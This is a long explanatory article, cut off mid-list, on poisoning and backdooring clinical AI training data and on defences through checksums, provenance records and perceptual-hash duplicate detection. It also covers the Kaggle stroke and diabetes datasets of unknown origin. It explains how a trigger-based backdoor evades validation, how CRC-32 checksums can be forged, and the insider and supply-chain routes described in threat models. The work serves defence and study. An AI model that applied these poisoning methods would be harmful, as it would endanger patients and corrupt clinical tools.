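# Training-data poisoning and backdoors in clinical AI: data provenance, checksums and detection

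## How clinical training data can be attacked and what checksums and provenance records do

Clinical AI models analyse X-rays, pathology slides, heart tracings or patient notes and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a draft text. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have marked "pneumonia" or "normal". Anyone who can change those examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the finished model works incorrectly. It may worsen the model's overall performance, or it may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

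Defenders can keep records of where the data came from and what each file contained on a given date, and they can search the data, the model or its inputs for signs of tampering. How well either method works depends on the stage at which the data was changed.

### One dataset, from scanner to retraining

In a hypothetical but typical project, a hospital group collects 100,000 chest X-rays to train a model that flags pneumonia. A technician takes each X-ray, and the machine sends it to the hospital's picture archive with a header containing the patient's name, the date and the view. Technicians and archive administrators can add or replace images at this point. De-identification software then removes the names. It rewrites every file, so nobody expects the output to match the input, and the analyst who runs the software (or the company that supplies it) could change pixels in the same pass.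 The labels are added next, and may come from radiologists, an outside contractor or a program that extracts diagnoses from written reports. An attacker at this stage can leave the images alone and change "pneumonia" to "normal" in a spreadsheet.

The data team now freezes a dataset version, a fixed list of images and labels under a version number. If the group has too few cases, it adds images from an outside supplier, along with any tampering the supplier did. Training often starts from a foundation model, a large pretrained model that others adapt to particular tasks, and the supplier of that model could have tampered with it too. The team then validates the trained model on images it held back. Deployment copies the finished model file to the hospital's servers, where an administrator or an intruder could swap it for another. Some months later the group retrains on newer X-rays, and attackers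 have all the earlier opportunities again. Engineers call this loop of building, releasing, monitoring and retraining models MLOps.

A partner hospital can also attack a model through federated learning, in which hospitals share model updates but keep their patient data on site. A dishonest or hacked partner can send a doctored update, and the others have no images to inspect. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker controls the model's parameters directly, rather than inserting or modifying training samples as in data poisoning. Model poisoning happens mostly in federated learning and through suppliers. The taxonomy lists control of the source code, including third-party libraries, as a separate capability.

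Among possible attackers, ordinary employees get the most attention in the medical literature. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats routine insider access as the main threat and names radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. The attacker it describes has no access to the model's code or the training servers and doesn't need it. An outsider can gain the same access as these employees, so "insider" is better understood as a level of access than as a job. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,214 records of techniques from 44 hacker groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted health care between 2017 and 2024. Twelve of the 44 used valid accounts, so the intruders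 logged in with real credentials and left log entries that look like normal staff activity.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

An attacker could place a small bright mark in the corner of 300 pneumonia images and label them "normal". In this example, the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is 0.3%. The model still learns what pneumonia looks like from the other images, but it also learns from the altered ones that the mark means "normal".

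Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. The figures below are invented for a test set of 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show pneumonia.

| Test | Model trained on clean data | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia images flagged, of 200 | 186 | 185 |
| Normal images passed as normal, of 800 | 752 | 751 |
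| Clean accuracy | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Same 200 pneumonia images with the mark added: called "normal" | 15 (7.5%) | 194 (97%) |

Ordinary validation covers the first three rows, where the models differ by two images in a thousand. Two training runs on identical data could easily produce that gap. Only the last row separates the models, and a tester cannot fill it in without knowing the mark. A larger test set of ordinary images would not help, because those images lack the trigger. Drawing the test images at random from the poisoned collection would also mislead the team. About three of the 1,000 would carry the mark and the false label, and the backdoored model would be scored as correct on them.

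Some other kinds of poisoning are easier to detect. NIST distinguishes availability attacks, which disrupt a system for its users generally, from integrity attacks, which push predictions toward the attacker's goal. If poisoning makes a model worse overall, the model has a fair chance of failing validation on clean images. Clean-label attacks are better hidden. The attacker has no control over the labels and alters only the content of the images, so a radiologist who re-read every label would find them correct.

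A backdoor usually requires someone to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. If the trigger is a bright mark on an X-ray, the attacker needs access to the images twice, perhaps years apart. In a radiology scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, the trigger is a patient characteristic, so the model misses pneumonia in one demographic group without anyone having to act after training. The errors would resemble health disparities that doctors already know about, so investigators might accept that explanation and look no further.

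### Hashes and manifests

A checksum here is the output of a cryptographic hash function. The most common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same output. Changing a single pixel flips about half of the output bits, in a pattern nobody can predict without running the function. SHA-256 is designed so that an attacker has no better way than trial and error to make a doctored X-ray with the same hash as a particular original. This would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts on average.

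Simpler error-detecting codes are also called checksums, but they don't protect against deliberate tampering. CRC-32, which is widely used in archive files and network equipment, treats the file as one long binary number and keeps the 32-bit remainder from a special kind of division. It catches accidental damage well, missing a random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases. But its arithmetic is linear, so flipping a given bit changes the remainder by a fixed pattern, whatever the rest of the file contains. Someone who has painted over part of a lung in a scan can therefore calculate which bits to flip in an unused header field, 32 at most, to restore the original remainder. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. In SHA-256, the effect of each bit depends on all the others, so an attacker can't cancel out a change this way.

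A data supplier has an easier task than a thief because the supplier can create both a harmless and a harmful file and search for any pair with the same checksum. For SHA-256, that search takes about 2<sup>128</sup> trials, which is still infeasible. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, which is a good reason not to accept checksums made with either from an outside party.

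A hash covers one file, and a manifest lists all of a dataset's files with their checksums. The manifest for the pneumonia collection would have 100,000 lines for the images and at least one more for the table of labels. If it left out the label table, an attacker could relabel the whole collection while every image still matched its checksum. Comparing the set of file names as well as the hashes also reveals added or deleted files. Hashing the manifest itself gives a 64-character value that identifies the version of the entire dataset and is short enough to print in a paper or a regulatory file.

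Checksums cannot reveal a replaced image if the attacker can also edit the manifest that lists the hashes. The attacker can simply recompute the image's hash and update the manifest. The team therefore has to keep the manifest, or at least its hash, where the people who handle the images cannot alter it, or digitally sign the manifest to show who approved it.

Harmless changes to a file also change its hash. If an archive re-saves an X-ray with a different lossless compression, the radiologist sees the same picture but the hash is entirely different. De-identifying a collection breaks the hash match for all of it at once. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to store any permanently resized, cropped or flipped item as a new entry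 and document the change. Together, such entries form the lineage, the recorded chain of steps from source data to dataset version to trained model. For de-identification, a useful entry would hold the hashes before and after, the software version and the operator's name. If the software is deterministic, an auditor could then rerun the step on a sample of originals and check that the outputs match.

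### Unchanged is not the same as trustworthy

Comparing a file with its recorded hash shows whether the file has changed since the hash was recorded, but not whether it was trustworthy at that point. If a technician slips the 300 marked images into the archive on Monday and the data team writes its manifest on Friday, every later check will pass as long as the poisoned images remain unchanged.

The second question belongs to provenance: where the data came from, who produced and labelled it, when and how. NSA draws the line in nearly the same place. Organisations that use third-party data must make sure that the data is not compromised when they take it in, and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. For the period afterwards the guidance offers definite techniques, among them hashes, signatures and an append-only ledger of changes. For the moment of intake it tells the organisation to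 verify, as far as possible, that the dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material, and to consider demanding a formal certificate from the supplier. That is a much softer instruction, and it is hard to see how it could be firmer. (The definition of "data integrity" that the guidance borrows from the US intelligence community covers provenance and lineage as well as the absence of unexpected change. The narrower sense, in which integrity means only that the data is unchanged, keeps the two questions apart.)

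If a contractor turns out to have sold false labels, the hospital group can use provenance records to find every image the contractor touched and every model trained on those images. The records also reveal batches with no traceable source. However, they cannot certify that the content is true. The NSA quotes an earlier statement that cryptographically secured metadata about a file's origin and edits does not alone let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

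Abtahi and colleagues describe an attack that checksums and provenance records would not catch. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people who book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. An AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into a written note, transcribes them accurately, and the notes later become training data. Every hash would match, and the provenance records would list the correct clinic, clinician and date, but the patients' histories would be false. Privacy law also makes it difficult to search across patients for the pattern. The scenario has no precedent, and Abtahi and colleagues give it low confidence.

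### What the defender holds

Where records are missing, a defender has to look for the poisoning itself. What defenders can examine varies widely, much as attackers vary in what they know about a system. Security researchers call attackers white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they can do little more than send it queries, and gray-box if they fall in between.

A hospital group that trained its own pneumonia model has the images, the labels and the model. It can recompute hashes and trace a suspicious image to its source. It can also run the training images through the model and compare their activations, the values the network computes internally for each input, to see whether some images labelled "normal" differ from the rest. If it finds a bad batch, it can delete it and retrain the model.

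A hospital that bought the model as a file has no training images to examine. It can compare the file's hash with the one the vendor published, and a match shows that the vendor's release arrived intact but gives no information about the training data. The hospital can also study the model's weights and activations, or search for a small pattern that flips the model's answers. The NSA wants developers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but this assurance is limited because it doesn't cover compromised data that the developers don't know about.

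A clinic that subscribes to a hosted AI service can only send images and read the answers. It has no model file to hash and may not learn that the provider has replaced the model. It can resubmit a fixed set of test X-rays every month and look for changed answers, and it can check whether a prediction stays the same after small alterations to the image. The monthly test would reveal a new model version, but it would reveal a backdoor only if one of the test images happened to contain the trigger.

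Methods that search for poisoning and backdoors also offer weaker guarantees than hashes. NIST points out that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that most defences are adopted because they seem to work in practice, so a new attack can defeat them. A matching SHA-256 hash makes it practically certain that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but a clean scan still leaves considerable doubt about whether there is a backdoor.

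### Projections and the missing incidents

Abtahi and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to work out how long a poisoned clinical model would go unnoticed. They built eight attack scenarios from 41 security studies dated 2019 to 2025.

| Target | Who alters what | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model for X-rays | Insider adds images through the picture archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
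| Language model for clinical decisions | Insider submits biased feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | Insider fakes feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model in federated learning | One compromised hospital sends poisoned updates | Over 1 year | Medium |
| AI medical scribe | Recruited patients recite scripted histories | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ transplant allocation | Insider edits historical records | 3–5 years | Low |
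| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider edits records of past crises | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial foundation model | State, vendor insider or competitor poisons pretraining | Over 1 year | Medium |

The confidence column is as important as the delays. No scenario has a "high" rating, which on the paper's scale means direct support from studies relevant to health care. "Medium" means support from analogous studies in related domains. A few hundred poisoned samples were often enough in the underlying experiments, but these were done in laboratory conditions, and the image experiments used mostly general-purpose photo collections, with some medical datasets.

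The estimates of detection delay are even less certain. Abtahi and colleagues attribute them to expert judgement, and the figures vary within the paper: commonly 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results, and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusions. For crisis triage, the table gives more than a year, while the text gives 6 to 12 months after the crisis. Nobody has timed the discovery of a real attack, so there was no data to calibrate the estimates against. They are useful for little beyond ranking systems by how long a fault might stay hidden. For example, a fault would plausibly go unnoticed for longer in a transplant system than in a scheduling tool, because transplant patients are few and their outcomes take years to appear.

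The paper describes its scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Its corresponding author, Farhad Abtahi, answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether he was suggesting that such attacks are happening in health care now (Karolinska Institutet, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, 2026). Web and news searches as of December 2026 turn up no documented case of anyone maliciously poisoning a clinical model. Rahi and colleagues also observe that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations. Their own records come from real intrusions, but they map the techniques from those intrusions onto AI systems without a case of a poisoned hospital model. They single out the model supply chain as a route because an attacker can plant a doctored weight file in a public repository without entering a hospital network.

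The lack of reported poisoning attacks is weak evidence of safety. A poisoned model would miss diagnoses, and staff would probably record these errors as software faults or bias, if they recorded them at all. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) used the recall and adverse-event databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They report that the relevant facts are scattered through millions of records, with much of the information in free text written by manufacturers and health professionals. They also read the public summaries that manufacturers file before selling a device. For over 65% of the devices that use machine learning, the summary either did not say how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method. Their main concern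 is false data fed to a device during use, which they consider easier to carry out than poisoning and harder to detect than any other attack.

Money may also explain the lack of recorded attacks. Ransomware pays the attacker directly, and it has been the leading cause of health-care breaches since 2020, according to industry reports that Rahi and colleagues cite. Corrupting a pneumonia classifier offers no such obvious profit. Abtahi and colleagues suggest parties that might profit, such as an insurer that wants fewer claims or a drug company that wants more prescriptions, but nobody has caught one doing this.

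## Stroke and diabetes datasets of unknown origin that reached clinical use

Public repositories are the cheapest outside source of training data, and Kaggle is probably the best known. It opened in 2010, Google bought it in 2017, and it had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to the history *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. Users upload the datasets and write the descriptions themselves.

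Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), searched Kaggle for data on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. He found many datasets but no information on where they had come from. With Nicole White, Gary Collins and the statistician Adrian Barnett, he traced two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes, through the medical literature. Nobody has shown that whoever made or uploaded the datasets intended harm, but the datasets reached models meant for patients, and an attacker could use the same route.

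### Nine items, no answers

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, assessed both datasets against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. According to ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026), the check covered who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how they sampled the patients, whether those patients were real, and whether there was ethical approval. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 (QUT, 2026). Their Kaggle pages gave a few details, but not when, where, why or how the data were collected.

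That score measures only how well a dataset is documented. Genuine patient records with a careless description would also score 0, and fabricated data could score 9 if the description named an invented hospital. So the team also examined the data. The stroke table has 5,110 rows and 12 columns, including body mass index, glucose level and smoking status. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the two datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real patients seldom share every measurement, and real clinical records have gaps because staff skip tests and patients don't come back.

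Neither oddity proves fabrication. Someone could have created the duplicates by merging real files clumsily, then deleted the incomplete rows. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that they could not verify the authenticity of either dataset and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice.

Researchers who used the stroke data also gave conflicting accounts of its source. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of these researchers were "clearly lying", since their accounts contradict one another. Some may have copied a guess from an earlier paper. One team admitted that the origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

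### From two tables to 125 studies

The study's journal version, published in *BMC Medicine* in June 2026, counts 125 peer-reviewed prediction-model studies built on the two tables. The February 2026 preprint counted 124, the number used in press reports that spring. No explanation for the change has been published. The team most likely found or reclassified one paper during revision, and the difference does not affect the conclusions.

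The studies came from 32 countries. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles went beyond comparing algorithms and made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice. Researchers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when the study appeared. A medical device patent owned by Caltech and the University of Southern California cites one of the models.

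The evidence that these models reached clinical use is limited. Retraction Watch describes three articles, presumably the ones behind the count. In one, the researchers wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, in another that they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic, and in the third that their model had successfully diagnosed a stroke. All three claims come from the developers, and the first is about future use. None of the published accounts identifies a patient harmed by a model or gives the number of patients any of the models assessed. The Medical Republic wrote that three models were "likely" applied in practice, which seems about right.

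Many models looked good enough to publish, but developers had tested them on held-back rows with the same unknown origin as the training rows. If a simple formula had generated the table, a model could recover the formula and score well without learning anything about strokes. Duplicates can inflate scores further, because the same "patient" can appear in both the training and test rows.

Eighty-six review articles then drew on the 125 studies. Barnett calls this a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review check the underlying data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 systematic review, included ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. It isn't established whether this review is among the 86, or whether all ten articles used the same Kaggle table. The Medical Republic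 reports that no policy document cited any of the 125 studies.

Corrections have been slow. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, according to QUT. If all seven are among the 125 papers, under 6% had been retracted. Notices for two of the retractions, both in *Scientific Reports*, state that the "provenance and validity" of the datasets "cannot be confirmed". Gibson and Barnett wanted expressions of concern on every paper and the removal of all online tools built on the data until someone could confirm its origin.

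### Film stars in a stroke dataset

Barnett and Gibson found a cruder example when they searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke". A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* by Alaa Mohamed of Mansoura University in Egypt and colleagues described a system meant to detect strokes from faces in real time. One of its two training sets was a Kaggle collection of 1,024 photographs of drooping faces, supposedly of different patients. It included two photographs of Sylvester Stallone, one as Rambo and one on the red carpet, and more than one each of George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig. The blogger Smut Clyde (2026) points out in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* that the uploader had described the images as collected from Google Images for an image-generation experiment. That description was on the dataset's page and should have disqualified the data at once.

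The less comical images may have been more harmful. Many showed Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that can be mistaken for a stroke. Doctors need to tell the two apart when a patient's face droops, but a model trained on these images would learn to classify both as stroke. An attacker who wanted to cause that error would have changed the labels in the same way.

Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but it stayed online. He then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs, several apparently of a minor, to a paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had taken the collection down without making any finding about the quality of the data, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. Kaggle tells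 the uploader why it removed a dataset, but other visitors see only an error page, so a team that had already trained a model on the photographs would not learn the reason from it. *Scientific Reports* had retracted its paper that used the photographs on 29 June, noting among other things that there was no information on whether the diagnoses had been confirmed. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same photographs.

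According to Dominy in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, more than 90 papers used a similar Kaggle dataset, of children's photographs labelled autistic or non-autistic, before a reviewer noticed. Barnett's group plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether such cases are common.

### The argument from popularity

Some researchers have defended the stroke table. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, listed 25 other articles that had used the same data and called it "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. In July, researchers justified using the table in a new preprint by describing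 it as "widely adopted" and saying that more than 100 articles had used it. They took that figure from the study in which Gibson and colleagues had counted the articles to warn against the data.

A dataset's popularity doesn't show where it came from, since each of those teams could have relied on the others. A better defence is that researchers who only want to compare algorithms may not need data from real patients. Kaggle takes roughly this position. Its spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" and said that these datasets were for benchmarking and development, not primary evidence for medical decisions. The 2026 paper *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* openly states that its researchers cannot confirm whether their 1,000 records are real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and it treats the data only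 as a benchmark for methods.

Most of the 125 studies can't be defended as pure benchmarks, because they include instructions for applying the models to patients. Even a benchmark has limited value if nobody knows how the data arose, because the algorithm that best recovers the formula behind artificial data may not be the best one for hospital records.

### What a checksum would have shown

If the uploader of the stroke table had published its SHA-256 value on the first day, every team that downloaded the table could have confirmed that its copy matched, but the 5,110 rows would have been just as unfit. Copies on other sites would pass the same check. One college's data portal lists a copy of a Kaggle table with the same name, *Stroke Prediction Dataset* (fedesoriano, 2024), and its source field contains only a Kaggle address with that username. Anyone tracing a matching file through that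 record would reach only an account name, and a digital signature would lead to the same account.

Deleting the few rows with missing values would change the hash, as re-saving an X-ray does, and merging datasets makes their origins even harder to trace. Elzeki (2026), in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, combined three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into 143,960 "patient records" and published them on another repository, Mendeley Data, with a new permanent identifier. It is not established whether the three include the stroke table that Gibson and colleagues examined. A checksum for the merged file would detect only changes made after the merger, and a user who verified it could easily mistake the file for a new clinical collection.

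Hashes could still have helped with the investigation. If journals had required each team to print the hash of its data file, the same 64 characters would have appeared in papers crediting Bangladeshi clinics and McKinsey, and an editor could have seen that at least one account was false. Publishers could also have searched for that hash to find affected papers, provided the teams had not edited the file.

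### Who could have checked

An uploader can write anything in a provenance field, so the field protects users only if it points to someone outside the repository who can confirm where the data came from.

| Field | An answer that others can check | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | A named hospital or study | The hospital or study office |
| Place and dates | The clinics and years covered | The clinics' own records |
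| Ethics approval | A committee and a reference number | The committee |
| Selection of patients | For example, every admission in a given year | The original investigators |
| Diagnosis | A scan or a clinician's assessment | The treating hospital |
| Real or synthetic | If synthetic, the program that made it | Anyone who reruns the program |

For the stroke and diabetes tables, the first field, the hospital's name, would probably have been enough. A developer could have e-mailed the hospital to check where the data came from, and a missing name would have been a reason to stop. The diagnosis field would have ruled out the photographs. An ethics reference is useful because journals are used to asking for one, although most of the 125 studies contained no ethics statement and this evidently stopped few of them. Researchers who reuse anonymous public data often need no new approval, so an editor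 would have to ask about approval for the original collection.

A known owner can also object when others misuse the data. Outside medicine, Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, found three papers whose authors claimed to have detected deception from brain recordings in her dataset, which contains no such recordings. One complaint led to a retraction decision in three days. The Canadian dental journal could likewise object once Barnett had traced its photographs. The stroke and diabetes tables had no known owner who could do so.

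Developers had the first duty to check the data, and Gibson has little sympathy for those who "didn't do the basics". Peer reviewers, editors, the researchers who wrote the 86 reviews and the clinics should have checked it after them. Graham Walker, a founder of the medical-calculator company MDCalc, wrote in a post quoted by The Medical Republic that each layer "assumed the previous one had done the work" and that nobody had.

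Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting. Journals can refuse papers, but of the 124 studies in the preprint, Springer Nature and MDPI had published 11 each and Elsevier nine, so a strict rule at any one of these publishers would have stopped fewer than a tenth. Kaggle could apply a rule to all its uploads, but it hosts over 550,000 datasets and relies on users to report where the data comes from. It also rewards the uploaders of popular datasets with rankings and badges. Its spokesperson said that the two tables broke no rules, and the stroke table was still online when Retraction Watch reported the removal of the photographs. Dominy contrasts such platforms with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, which employs full-time staff to validate new data before release. Kaggle could hardly do this for every upload, but it could require uploaders to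 declare whether medical data is real, synthetic or of unknown origin. Clinics have the strongest reason to check the models they use, whatever the law requires, and they have the fewest to check.

A malicious uploader would have had an easier job than the hospital insider whom Abtahi and colleagues describe, and would have needed only a free account. Where developers trained only on the uploaded table, the uploader could have poisoned up to 100% of the training data. The uploader would also have controlled the test data, so even crude poisoning that made a model worse for real patients could have passed validation. However, the attacker could not have chosen which clinics adopted the model, and a backdoor would still have worked only if its trigger appeared in a patient's record.

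## Tracing copies and sources in a collection of 565,000 medical scans

Gibson and colleagues traced two small tables through the papers that used them. Medical scans are harder to trace because developers merge public datasets into large collections and then merge the collections. AbdomenCT-1K, a collection from 2020, combined about 1,000 CT scans from six datasets. By 2025, FOMO300k had about 300,000 MRI scans from 37 datasets. Merging copies any tampering in a source dataset into the new collection, and the names of the source hospitals are often lost in the process.

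In *Dataset Collections* (2026), Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg measured how much of this material is the same scan under different names. They gathered 564,885 volumes (three-dimensional scans made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels) from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 duplicate pairs among 64,888 of the volumes. The pairs outnumber the volumes because a scan that appears in five datasets makes ten pairs. Removing the surplus copies would shrink the collection by 7.2%, to 524,250 volumes.

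The study was about duplication, not attacks. Its main concern was the risk that developers test models on scans already used to train them. But anyone who has to recall a tampered scan also needs to find its copies, and checksums are often useless for finding them.

### Why copies of a scan have different checksums

Scanners usually store images in DICOM, the standard medical format. De-identification rewrites the headers of these files, so their checksums no longer match those of the originals. The open-source program *QICOM* (2026), for example, deletes manufacturers' private header fields and replaces names, dates and identifiers. In NIfTI, a research format, it clears the header text and the original file name that gzip stores in the compressed file.

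DICOM assigns each image a unique number, the SOP Instance UID, which can help identify copies. Kirchhoff and colleagues regard such identifiers as the gold standard where they survive, but de-identification tools often replace them. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which the software hashes each identifier, keeps the first 19 digits and writes the old and new numbers to a mapping file. Only someone with that file can link a published scan to the original. Some teams discard the file. Images they later add to the same study will not receive matching identifiers, according to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023).

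Checksums are even less useful for matching a scan to a copy in another format. A CT scan in DICOM is usually a folder of several hundred files, one for each slice, while NIfTI stores the whole volume in a single file, so there are no two equivalent files to compare. A chest X-ray is a single file in both DICOM and JPEG, but the contents of the two files differ. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a dataset derived wholly from MIMIC-CXR, which has the same images in DICOM, but no checksum from one will match the other. Hashing only the decoded pixels would not help, because JPEG compression discards fine detail.

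In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour MRI images, which a Kaggle user named Nickparvar had assembled from three sources. None of its 1,600 test images had the same MD5 checksum as any of the 5,600 training images. But when the team shrank every image to 64×64 grey pixels and measured how closely each pair correlated, they found that 460 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical match in the training set. SHA-256 would also have missed these matches, because the files differ.

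Checksums work well for finding files that were copied unchanged. SARTAJ was one of the three sources for Nickparvar's collection, and 2,670 of its 3,264 images reappear there byte for byte. It makes sense to run the checksum comparison first, because it takes little computation and a match is conclusive, but finding no matches doesn't prove that there are no copies.

### A hash that survives small changes

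A perceptual hash is a short code that stays similar when an image changes slightly. Kirchhoff and colleagues adapted a simple method for photographs to 3D scans:

1. Resample the scan to a grid of 16×16×16, which gives 4,096 brightness values whatever the original size.
2. Find the median of those values.
3. Write 1 for each value above the median and 0 for each of the others. The result is a code of 4,096 bits.
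4. To compare two scans, count the positions at which their codes differ. This count is the Hamming distance.
5. Flag the pair as duplicates if the distance is 100 or less, about 2.4% of the bits.

A 2×2×2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a scan's eight values are 85, 12, 91, 77, 30, 40, 66 and 22. The median is 53, halfway between 40 and 66, so the code is 10110010. The table compares this invented scan with four others.

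| Version | Eight values | Code | Bits that differ | Same SHA-256? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to another format | 85, 12, 91, 77, 30, 40, 66, 22 | 10110010 | 0 | No |
| Brightened by 10 | 95, 22, 101, 87, 40, 50, 76, 32 | 10110010 | 0 | No |
| Slightly cropped | 80, 15, 88, 52, 33, 58, 70, 20 | 10100110 | 2 | No |
| Another patient | 20, 75, 35, 60, 90, 15, 25, 80 | 01011001 | 6 | No |

SHA-256 shows only that the converted copy and the other patient's scan both differ from the original file, while the perceptual hash distinguishes the copy from the other patient's scan. Brightening doesn't change the perceptual hash because the median rises with all the other values. Cropping does change it, because each grid cell now covers slightly different tissue and values near the median can cross it. A tolerance of 2.4% would allow no differing bits in an eight-bit code, so the search would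 miss the cropped copy.

Checking every pair of volumes would take about 160 billion comparisons, so the DKFZ team used an index that retrieves only the most likely neighbours of each scan. In a random sample of 50,000 volumes, an exhaustive search found 5,552 whose closest match in another dataset was within the threshold. The index found the same match for 5,539 of them.

Code length matters a great deal in medicine, where thousands of images show the same body part in the same pose. Vangala and colleagues tried a common 64-bit perceptual hash, with a tolerance of five bits, on a set of children's chest X-rays in which checksums and pixel comparison had found no duplicates. The hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies. The DKFZ code is 64 times as long and tolerates a smaller share of differing bits, which probably explains much of its better precision, although the two hashes also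 compute their bits differently.

### How many copies the search missed

The DKFZ team checked the method by eye, labelling 5,000 pairs, each a scan and its closest candidate. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were true duplicates, so its precision (the share of flagged pairs that are correct) was about 99%. Of the 4,000 pairs it had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates.

Recall, the share of all duplicates that the method flags, cannot be calculated by dividing the 989 flagged duplicates by the 1,963 duplicates in the sample. The result, 50%, depends on how many pairs the team chose to draw from each side of the threshold. If the team had drawn 8,000 unflagged pairs with the same share of duplicates among them, the result would have been 34%. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against this use of the sample.

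The standard hash found 56,051 of the 118,487 known duplicate pairs. The team found the other 62,436 by adjusting the method to particular datasets and by tracing overlaps manually. The standard hash's recall is therefore at most about 47%, and lower if more duplicates remain undiscovered, as they almost certainly do. Although a pair it flags is very likely a copy, a scan it doesn't flag may still have several copies in the collection.

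Some of the missed pairs are duplicates only in a loose sense, such as two reconstructions of one CT scan or images of one patient taken at different times after an injection of contrast dye. The team counted these because they can make a test set unreliable, just as exact copies do. A search for tampering would need a stricter definition, since an attacker who adds a mark to one reconstruction leaves the other unchanged.

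Some true copies also went undetected, and a controlled test shows why. The team altered each of 883 CT scans and compared the result with the original.

| Alteration | Altered scans still within 100 bits | Scans for which another patient's altered scan was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme brightness values | 96.2% | 3 of 883 |
| Cropping 2 voxels from each side | 8.7% | 8 of 883 |
| Adding 2 voxels to each side | 7.8% | 38 of 883 |
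| Capping and cropping | 8.5% | 7 of 883 |

Trimming two voxels is a routine step that no radiologist would notice, but it hid more than nine in ten copies. Someone could also do it deliberately to hide a copy. The right-hand column shows that the cropped copy was nearly always still the closest match, but fell outside the threshold. An investigator with one suspect scan could therefore check its nearest few neighbours, whatever their distance, though finding the right one would be harder among half a million volumes than among 883.

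### Reuse as a graph

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe lineage as a directed graph. Each dataset is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the second contains or derives from the first. Their examples include these routes:

- LiTS, a set of liver-tumour scans, went into AbdomenCT-1K and also into CT-ORG. AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later included both.
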